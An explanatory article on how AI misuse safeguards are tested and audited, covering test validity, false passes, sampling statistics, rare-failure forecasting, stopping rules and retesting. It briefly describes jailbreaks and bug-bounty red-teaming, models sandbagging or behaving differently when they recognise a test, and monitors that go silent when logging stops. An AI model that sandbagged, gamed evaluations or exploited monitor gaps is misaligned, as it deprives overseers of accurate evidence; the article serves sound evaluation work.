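# Testing and auditing AI safety measures, and checking that the tests work

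## Safety measures, tests and audits: the basic terms

A safety measure is anything people put in place to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. For example, developers of large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, monitor how customers use the models, close accounts, and keep experimental versions in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. A misuse safeguard is a safety measure meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model.

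Safety measures can fail without anyone noticing, so developers, government institutes and outside organisations test them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company's argument that such a model is safe to release depends on the safeguards, and the evidence that they work comes largely from tests.

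For example, a developer might be about to release a chat assistant that knows a lot about biology. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, checks every request and draft reply, and blocks the exchange if it looks like help with a biological weapon. To test the classifier, biosecurity specialists write 500 harmful requests, and an engineer sends them to a copy of the assistant with the classifier switched on. A grader, either a person or another program, decides whether each reply gave the user real help. The classifier passes if no more than five of the 500 replies gave real help.

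The test procedure consists of the cases, the environment, the version of the system, the grader and the rule for passing. Changing any of these can change the result, even if the classifier stays the same. If the engineer's copy runs a newer classifier than the public product does, or if the grader counts a vague but usable reply as a refusal, the score will be inaccurate for the public product, however carefully the specialists wrote their requests.

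A false pass is a passing result for a measure that does not work, and a false alarm is a failing result for one that does. The detection rate, which statisticians also call sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the test catches. If 100 defective classifiers were tested and 60 failed, the detection rate would be 60 percent and the other 40 results would be false passes. False passes and false alarms are errors of the test, separate from the classifier's own errors, such as letting a weapons question through or blocking a student who asks how vaccines work. People use "false positive" for errors of either kind, so the two are easy to confuse.

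An audit is broader than a test: it examines a claim about safety, using tests and records as evidence, and the auditor is accountable for the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. An audit can combine both. Suppose the developer claims that the classifier screens every request from the public. A test of 500 requests could not prove this. An auditor would have to read the configuration of the live service, compare version numbers, ask engineers which customers have exemptions, and perhaps rerun part of the test. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with deep access to non-public information, whereas Bengio and colleagues also count a company's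 reviews of itself as audits.

### Three questions behind one score

Suppose that none of the replies to the 500 requests contains any help. The classifier may have worked. Or the assistant may lack the biology knowledge to help anyone, in which case the replies would have been just as harmless with the classifier switched off. The test may also be poor. For example, the requests may have been so blunt that a list of banned words would have stopped them, or the grader may have been unable to recognise a dangerous laboratory protocol.

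To find out whether a model is capable of harm, evaluators need to test it without its safeguards, using a version that does not refuse requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls this version the pre-mitigation assistant. SecureBio, an independent organisation that assesses models for biological risks, asks developers for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. It also tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get.

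Testing whether the safety measure works means comparing those versions. Clymer and colleagues score a reply 0 if it is no help at all and 1 if it is as helpful as the pre-mitigation assistant's reply. If the unprotected assistant in the example gives real help on 400 of the 500 requests and the protected one on 4, the safeguards have clearly reduced harmful help. If the unprotected assistant gives real help on only 3, the developer has learned almost nothing about the classifier. The developer may still have a different good reason to release the model, namely that it cannot do the harm. That reason will no longer hold as models improve, and a developer who wrongly credited the safeguards may not discover the mistake until then.

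Whether the test works is a separate matter again. Clymer and colleagues set out what has to be true before a good score counts for anything:

- The requests represent what real users would ask for on the way to a weapon.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in the released product.
- The red team, the people who search on purpose for ways around the safeguards, are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for, and have comparable resources and a reason to try hard.
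- The model behaves in the test as it will behave in deployment, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

The classifier's score is not evidence for any of these, so the developer has to establish each of them by other means. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), which describes practice at Google DeepMind, borrows two terms from the social sciences for this kind of check. Internal validity is whether the measurement is accurate, and external validity is whether the result carries over to other settings. The paper describes external validity as a major challenge because evaluators mostly work in controlled and somewhat artificial conditions. One remedy it suggests is to model the test requests on how customers already use such products.

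### Five steps for evaluating a misuse safeguard

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a sequence of steps for developers to follow. The institute is a British government body that has tested the safeguards of several leading models, some before release and some after.

A developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. The institute suggests starting from the usage policy and rewriting its rules for users as requirements for the safeguards, which a test can show are not met. For example, "Users may not use the assistant to make weapons" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from getting help with making weapons." The statement should also name the attackers and the assumptions. For the classifier, it might say that a novice must not be able to get replies that bring them meaningfully closer to a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues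 define a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This requirement doesn't cover a trained virologist backed by a state laboratory, so passing the test doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop her.

The next step is a plan that lists the safeguards. The institute calls the classifier a system safeguard, along with training the assistant to refuse, because both operate on an attacker who already has access. Identity checks and account bans are access safeguards. Maintenance safeguards keep the rest effective over time. For example, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues pays people to report jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and updates its models every 24 hours using those reports. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that the safeguards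 should be judged separately for each major form in which a company offers the model. If vetted vaccine researchers get a version with a more lenient classifier, a pass for the public app does not cover that version.

The third step, gathering and documenting evidence, takes the most work. The fixed set of 500 requests shows how the classifier handles wording that the specialists thought of in advance, whereas a red team reacts to each block and tries something else. Clymer and colleagues record how long each red-team member spends evading the safeguards and how many harmful requests they get answered in that time, which gives a curve of effort against success. This is more informative than a percentage, because a safeguard that takes an attacker two months of work to evade may be good enough, but one that takes an afternoon is not.

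Developers test safeguards both singly and together. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, single tests locate the weak component, while combined tests give a clearer picture of realistic conditions and can expose faults that arise only when parts that work alone are combined. In the example, if refusal training leads the assistant to decline all 500 requests by itself, nobody learns that the classifier has stopped running. Some safeguards also interfere with tests of others. A red team whose accounts keep getting banned spends less of its time looking for jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues leave the accounts open in the main test, tell the red teamers when they would have been banned, and add time to their scores. A separate team works out how much delay a ban would actually cause.

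Evidence about a safeguard should also cover harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would score perfectly on the 500 harmful requests but be useless as a product. GovAI therefore wants developers to report how often their safeguards block harmless requests, along with results on shared benchmarks so that companies can be compared.

Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments, because people will find jailbreaks that were unknown at release. For the classifier, the plan would specify who repeats the test and which events require repeating it sooner than scheduled. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

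The last step is to decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient, and to write down why. The institute recommends showing this justification to outside parties for criticism and possibly publishing a redacted version. The justification can take the form of a safety case, a structured argument in which smaller claims support a larger one. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain kind of risk above a set threshold. Three claims support it: that the assistant could add to this risk only by helping novices along one particular route, that the safeguards and the developer's responses keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place as long as the product runs.

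Safeguard tests need a threshold for acceptable results. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the difficulty as choosing metrics and setting limits on them for a given level of risk. Without such a limit, there is no way to tell whether five harmful replies out of 500 is a good result. The safety case uses a model to convert red-team hours into an estimate of risk. That model is based partly on a survey of experts, so any errors in their judgement affect the estimate. The institute presents the safety case as one possible path, and GovAI finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

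None of the five steps in the institute's outline is dedicated to checking the test itself. The closest is the advice to have third parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. This helps guard against self-interest, but it helps less when the third parties share the developer's assumptions about what an attack looks like.

### Tests that guide development and tests that support a release

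The developer's engineers will run the 500 requests many times before release to check whether the latest change improved the classifier. Weidinger and colleagues call these tests development evaluations and distinguish them from assurance evaluations, which are done before a decision about public release, independently of the development team and with prompts it has never had access to.

The prompts are kept apart because a test becomes less useful as people work towards it. Test items can end up in a model's training data, which is called data contamination. Even without contamination, engineers who keep whatever raises the score will end up with a classifier that suits those particular requests. This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose that after weeks of adjustment the classifier blocks 498 of the 500 requests. Specialists who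 have had no contact with the team then write 500 new ones, and it blocks 430. The first score accurately reflects progress on the old requests, but the second is the one that matters for the release, and it means 70 requests got through, far more than the limit of five.

SecureBio guards against this in several ways. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside, and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the others. A mismatch suggests that the other tasks have leaked or that someone has trained on them. It also plants canary strings, distinctive bits of text that make leaked test material easier to trace. It gives developers only summary statistics, so they cannot single out the tasks their model failed and optimise for those.

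If a test is secret, however, outsiders cannot find its mistakes. Weidinger and colleagues want the scientific community to scrutinise evaluation methods, but they also warn that fully open tests invite contamination. Tests run during training and tests run later cannot replace each other. Results that arrive during training can still shape the model, while later tests give a more accurate picture of the harm that actually occurs, but when less of the design can be changed.

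### What a pass is worth

How much should a pass reassure the person who has to approve the release? The answer depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate, and how common defects were to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the three. Assume that 10 percent of classifiers of this kind are defective, meaning that they do not meet the stated requirement, that the test catches 60 percent of the defective ones, and that it gives a false alarm for 5 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 classifiers, the results would on average be these:

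| | Pass | Fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 classifiers that pass, 40 are defective. As a formula:

P(defect | pass) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5%

A pass therefore lowers the chance of a defect from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. This slightly more than halves the risk, but most people would take "passed" to mean a good deal more than that. A fail is also ambiguous, because only 60 of the 105 failing classifiers, about 57 percent, are defective. A developer whose classifier fails therefore has some reason to examine the test as well as the classifier.

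Eliminating false alarms would hardly help someone who relies on a pass, because the chance of a defect after a pass would still be about 4.3 percent. Raising the detection rate from 60 to 90 percent instead would reduce that chance to 1.2 percent. A test that failed defective and sound classifiers equally often would leave it at 10 percent, however many requests the test contained. The chance also depends on how common defects are before testing. If half of a new kind of safeguard were defective, the chance of a defect after a pass on the original test would be about 30 percent.

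In practice, the developer has to estimate a test's detection rate. A record of passes is not enough for this, because a false pass looks exactly like a true one. The usual method is to deliberately put known faults into the system and count how many the test finds. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that when red-teaming identifies no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low, since faults often escape detection, particularly when the red team has limited access or resources.

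A detection rate also holds only for conditions like those in which it was measured, and conditions in real use differ. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They find that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. In experiments, some models have also underperformed during evaluations. A model can also score well and still behave badly towards users. In one study they cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed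 close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system may fail. Researchers have got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense, a weakness that a test of 500 present-tense requests would not have revealed.

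## Choosing samples and deciding how many trials are enough

A test of 500 requests stands in for the millions that users will send later, so its result depends on which cases the evaluators choose and how many they run. Single prompts take the least work, with one request, one reply and one grade each. Conversations take longer but can reveal failures that appear only after many turns. In an agent run, a model works through a whole task with tools such as a browser or a command line, and may take hundreds of actions. Evaluators can also sample stored transcripts, the records of earlier tests or of real use. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University describe checking the transcripts of AI agents on a customer-service benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores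 did not reveal. However, transcripts cover only what users or testers happened to try, and finding rare events can require scanning a very large number of them.

The failure rate also depends on the unit. If an agent takes 200 actions per run and breaks a rule once in every ten runs, it fails in 10 percent of runs but in only 0.05 percent of actions. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second will probably think the agent is much safer than it is.

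### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

In a random sample, every case in the population has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the population. But a random sample contains few cases of any rare kind. Suppose the assistant receives a million requests in a week, 20,000 of them about biology, and the safeguards fail on 0.4 percent of the biology requests. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include about 60 on biology, with a 79 percent chance that none of the 60 is a failure.

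A stratified sample avoids this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and drawing a set number of cases at random from each. Risk-based sampling puts most of the trials where evaluators expect failures to be common or especially harmful. The evaluators in the example might test 1,500 biology requests and 1,500 others, and find six failures in the first group (0.4 percent) and none in the second. Biology makes up only 2 percent of the traffic, so weighting each group by its real share gives an overall rate of 0.02 × 0.4 percent = 0.008 percent, or 80 failures in a million requests. The unweighted rate of 6 in 3,000, or 0.2 percent, would give 2,000.

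The evaluators learn less about other requests from this design. With no failures in 1,500 of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.2 percent, or almost 2,000 failures among 980,000 requests. A risk-based sample also depends on the evaluators' beliefs about where the risk is. If the safeguards have a weakness in, say, requests for fiction, a sample concentrated on biology will probably miss it.

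### Searching for failures

A red team changes its approach each time an attack is blocked, so its attempts are not a sample from a population. One successful attack proves that the safety measure can fail, but the share of attacks that succeed is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were chosen to succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures so rare that no user would ever come across them, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

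Anthropic ran such a search on its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put a revised version online for about a week, and 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

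The second result does not contradict the first, because the system and the questions had changed between the two rounds. But it shows how little 3,000 unsuccessful hours can guarantee about the next few thousand. Dividing four by 300,000 would not give a useful failure rate, since most of those chats were steps in somebody's search. The hours are more informative, for the same reason that Clymer and colleagues record them.

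### What a clean result can show

When a random sample contains no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. To find out how much higher, let p be the true failure rate and assume that the trials are independent. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and n trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

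(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. That allows up to 1,000 failures in a million requests of the same kind. If all 500 requests in the earlier example were clean, they would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6 percent, or 6,000 in a million. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

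If the test finds failures, the bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and about 10.5/n after five. The rule in the example allowed up to five harmful replies in 500, or 1 percent, but a classifier that passes with exactly five could have a true failure rate of 2.1 percent. A classifier with a true rate of 1.5 percent, which is above the limit, would pass about 24 percent of the time by luck. The number of trials therefore limits the detection rate of the whole test, even if the requests are realistic and the grader makes no mistakes.

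### Why similar cases count for less

The bound assumes independent trials, and test sets often break that assumption. Writing good test prompts is slow, so evaluators may have a model paraphrase each of 300 prompts ten times, which gives 3,000 trials. But if the classifier blocks one version of a prompt, it will probably block the other nine too, so those nine add less information than nine new prompts would.

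Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same cluster. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For ten versions of each prompt and a correlation of 0.5:

design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

effective sample size = 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545

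bound after zero failures ≈ 3/545 ≈ 0.55 percent

So the same 3,000 trials without a failure are now consistent with up to 5,500 failures per million requests, instead of 1,000. If the trials used 1,000 prompts in three versions each, the design effect would be 2 and the upper bound would be 0.2 percent, or 2,000 failures per million.

Using the design effect in the zero-failure bound is an approximation, and r is hard to estimate. It can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same. Evaluators have to take r from earlier tests that found failures, or from graded scores, which vary more than pass/fail results.

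Paraphrases are still worth testing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each. Rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, even though the model wasn't trying to get around any safeguard. A test that uses one wording per request could easily miss a wording that produces a harmful reply.

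### The benchmark's own items and the wider population

Repeating the same prompts also raises the question of whether the score should describe those prompts or others like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two targets separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

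If a model always gets the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong on a 100-question benchmark, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent, with no uncertainty. But it would probably score slightly differently on another 100 questions of the same kind. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so a 95 percent confidence interval for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all questions of this kind, runs from about 72 to 88 percent.

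When a model's answers vary from run to run, there are two sources of variation. For k questions with m runs each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is:

(variance between questions) / k + (variance within questions) / (k × m)

More runs shrink the second term but not the first, so beyond some point only new questions help. The correlation r in the design effect is the between-question share of the total variance.

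NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains what goes wrong when evaluators confuse benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy. The common method averages the scores over all questions and calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting confidence interval is valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. One classifier may therefore beat another on a particular set of 500 requests even though a developer has little reason to expect it to do better on other requests.

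Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models on data from 22 models and three benchmarks. This method treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a population and estimates it along with each model's ability. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. It also separated variation among answers to the same question from variation between questions. The models averaged about 83 percent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. But on the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent, and their performance varied more from question to question.

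In a safety test, an agent that always fails on the same 30 of 100 tasks gets the same score as one that fails on a different 30 each time. A developer can fix the first agent's failures or block those 30 tasks, but cannot predict where the second agent will fail. For this reason, the Princeton researchers run each task five times and want NIST's guidance on benchmark tests to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

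These calculations help only if the questions in the test are representative of the wider population. The 500 requests in the earlier example stopped being representative once engineers had adjusted the classifier to them.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Even a perfect random sample may be far too small to catch rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would occur about a hundred times in ten billion prompts of real use.

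Jones and colleagues draw information from a test without failures by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies. For one specific harmful text, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word or part of a word.

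These small probabilities matter in two ways. They add up, so a million prompts with a one-in-a-million chance each have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful reply. And a larger set of prompts will tend to contain a worse worst prompt. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggest that in this upper range the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

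log(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line to shares too small for the test to contain. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that factor were one half, the result might look like this:

| Worst prompt among | Elicitation probability | Source of the figure |
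| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 3 percent | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 18 percent | forecast |

In this invented case, each of the 1,000 prompts a developer tested would fail no more than one time in a thousand, but the developer should expect the first 100,000 prompts to include one that fails almost one time in five.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which leaves out other wordings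 of the same information. A smaller experiment counted any reply that contained a key piece of information. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such a reply more than half the time in 75 percent of cases. All the experiments drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source and extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000.

Angell and colleagues have since found a way to estimate elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 replies to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it produced only its single most likely reply, but it answered 74 percent harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. Sampling on that scale takes too much compute for routine use, so they used importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations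 to make an unsafe version, sample replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate for the original model is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated sampling from the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

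They also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new prompts. They randomly assigned 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to the test and 70 percent to the imagined deployment, and the forecasts were reliable. However, most requests probably had some wordings in each group, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for new kinds of requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum got less encouraging results when they applied the forecast of Jones and colleagues to toxic prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst score among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

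The forecast error has several sources. Random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast a little too high. If the true curve bends away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack, because the line then describes only the ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low. A better formula can't fix this if the ordinary scores contain no information about the rare ones.

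Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The language models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. For now, a high forecast is a good reason to investigate before release, but a low forecast is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the prompts that cause the worst failures may be of a kind the test never included.

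### Deciding when to stop

Fixing the number of trials in advance can be wasteful, since some results become clear after a few trials while others need many. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released an open-source tool called optstop that decides during a test whether more trials are worth running. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that the tool repeatedly calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability given the data and some prior assumptions. It stops when the interval is narrower than a set width or has almost stopped shrinking. The paper's main experiments used a 97 percent interval and a width threshold of 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points on either side. The tool applies these rules to repeats of one item and to whole groups of items.

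Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each. He ran all the trials and recorded where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by between 57 and 97 percent and changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests that evaluators also start by running all the trials alongside the tool, before they let it stop a live test.

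A margin of 2.5 points is fine for a mathematics benchmark but too wide for a safeguard whose failure rate must stay below 0.1 percent. To account for rare events, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, so the real interval has to be narrower than one percentage point. In a simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, this takes about 350 trials without a failure instead of about 70. The tool uses a more complicated model, so its numbers will differ somewhat, but 350 such trials would still leave a bound of about 0.9 percent on the failure rate. An evaluator who needs 0.1 percent has to set a much smaller target width.

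Even the lowest score in the nine settings was around 5 percent, so they did not test this protection, and Pilditch checked it separately. He also notes that the intervals may be too narrow when the true rate is close to zero. In simulations of the model for pass-or-fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so about 80 percent of the time. Some of the stopped tests were also very short. One would have ended after 54 trials on a benchmark of 200 items, so most of the items would never have been run. That may not matter for an average score, but the test would miss a failure that occurs only on a skipped item.

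A similar problem affects repeats of a single prompt. UK AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its Inspect testing software, says a common use of early stopping is to skip an item's remaining repeats once the results have been consistent. This is sensible for most capability tests, but if a harmful reply appears only once in several thousand tries, it would skip the trials most likely to reveal it.

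Stopping because the result looks good is worse. For example, suppose a classifier fails on 2 percent of requests and passes the test if its observed failure rate is 1 percent or less. If the evaluators always run 1,000 trials, it passes about 1 percent of the time. If they instead check the total after every 100 trials and stop as soon as the rate is 1 percent or less, with a limit of 1,000 trials, it passes about 47 percent of the time. Most of these passes come at the first check, when one lucky batch is enough, and each later check adds another chance. Even though the evaluators would report every trial they ran, the reported failure rate after a pass would be at most half the true one.

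Anyone relying on a pass needs to know how often a defective classifier would get one, and that depends on the stopping rule. Pilditch appeals to the Bayesian principle that the stopping rule doesn't change an estimate made from the same data and prior assumptions, which is correct but applies only to the estimate. Optstop's main rule is based on the width of the interval, not on whether the score is good. The score still affects when a run stops, because intervals for pass-or-fail results are narrowest near 0 and 100 percent. A run that happens to have no early failures will therefore stop sooner, which is one more reason for extra caution at low rates.

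Evaluators can avoid the problem by fixing the number of trials in advance, or by using a sequential test, which sets stricter limits to account for repeated checks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, calls for wider use of sequential tests, with stopping rules that fit the purpose of each evaluation.

### What item response theory adds

Another way to save trials is to choose the items that provide the most information. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply a method from school and aptitude testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version they use, the probability that a model gives the desired response to an item is:

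P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50 percent. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88 percent of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 12 percent of the time. If a is 0.5, those rates are 62 and 38 percent, so the item is much less useful for telling which model is better.

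The eight safety benchmarks measured more than one quality. Three factors accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the models' abilities: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, measured nearly the same thing, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A model can therefore raise its scores on the first two by refusing more of everything. An average over all the benchmarks would hide this and would count strict refusal several times. Do-Not-Answer, another benchmark of harmful requests, grouped with the truthfulness test, so a benchmark's label is not a reliable guide to what it measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names are only summaries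 and that they cannot tell from the data whether there are two factors or three.

The method can also shorten the tests. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. The advantage shrinks quickly with more items, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A developer who wants to compare many training versions using few items could use the short tests, but one who can run 50 items may do just as well with a random sample, which requires no data on other models.

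These short tests are poorly suited to finding rare failures. The method relies on items that separate models from each other. Items that every model passes contribute nothing, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them before the analysis. But a safety audit may need to keep a request that every earlier model refused, because it would be alarming if a new model answered it. The researchers also collected only one response per item and reduced random variation between replies as far as possible, so their data contain almost no information about harmful replies that appear once in thousands of tries.

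The same calculations can expose suspicious patterns of answers, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones, even if the model's total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to act with maximum caution during a test, either throughout or only on some items. They treat this as a form of sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance on a test. With a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of normal models, the check for suspicious patterns caught 90 percent or more of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some items, but only 35 percent of those in which it changed throughout. Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97 percent. If only one model in a hundred sandbagged, a 10 percent false alarm rate would make about eleven of every twelve flags false.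 The models in the experiment were following simple instructions, and one trained to evade such checks might be much harder to catch.

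## When to test, and what should trigger a new test

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test, however many trials the test contained. Suppose the classifier in the running example passes in March. In April an engineer retrains it, in May the company gives the assistant a web browser, and in June somebody publishes a new jailbreak. By then, the March score is a poor guide to the current product.

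Evaluators can test before release, at fixed intervals, after particular events, continuously, or without notice. Developers usually need several of these, because each misses faults that another would catch.

A pre-release test can reveal a fault before any customer encounters it, while the developer can still postpone the launch. But it covers only the attacks that people know or can invent by then. Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people can try to break the safeguards after release. Even those who mean no harm may share jailbreaks that a malicious novice can use.

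Tests at fixed intervals don't depend on anyone noticing a change, so they can catch faults that nobody recorded. They miss faults that appear and disappear between tests, and deadlines can make the tests worse. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, called for evaluations every three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and used the extra time to draw out more of the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is plausible, but a company that has just missed a deadline also has an interest in a longer interval.

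Testing after particular events is the quickest way to find faults caused by changes. It misses those faults when nobody recognises the event or when the change looks too small to matter.

Continuous testing means monitoring real use or keeping a red team constantly at work. It can catch short-lived faults and new attacks, but each check is usually shallower than a large test before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's offline monitoring, which examines records after the event, to most internal use of its frontier agents. If logging stops, such a monitor receives no records and raises no alarms, so the system appears to have no problems.

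Unannounced tests show how a safety measure works when nobody has prepared for the auditors. They require standing access, and staff may mistake the test for an attack and spend hours responding to it. Even if the staff don't expect the test, the model may recognise it from its contents.

### Events that call for a new test

A developer can list the triggers in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them under pressure:

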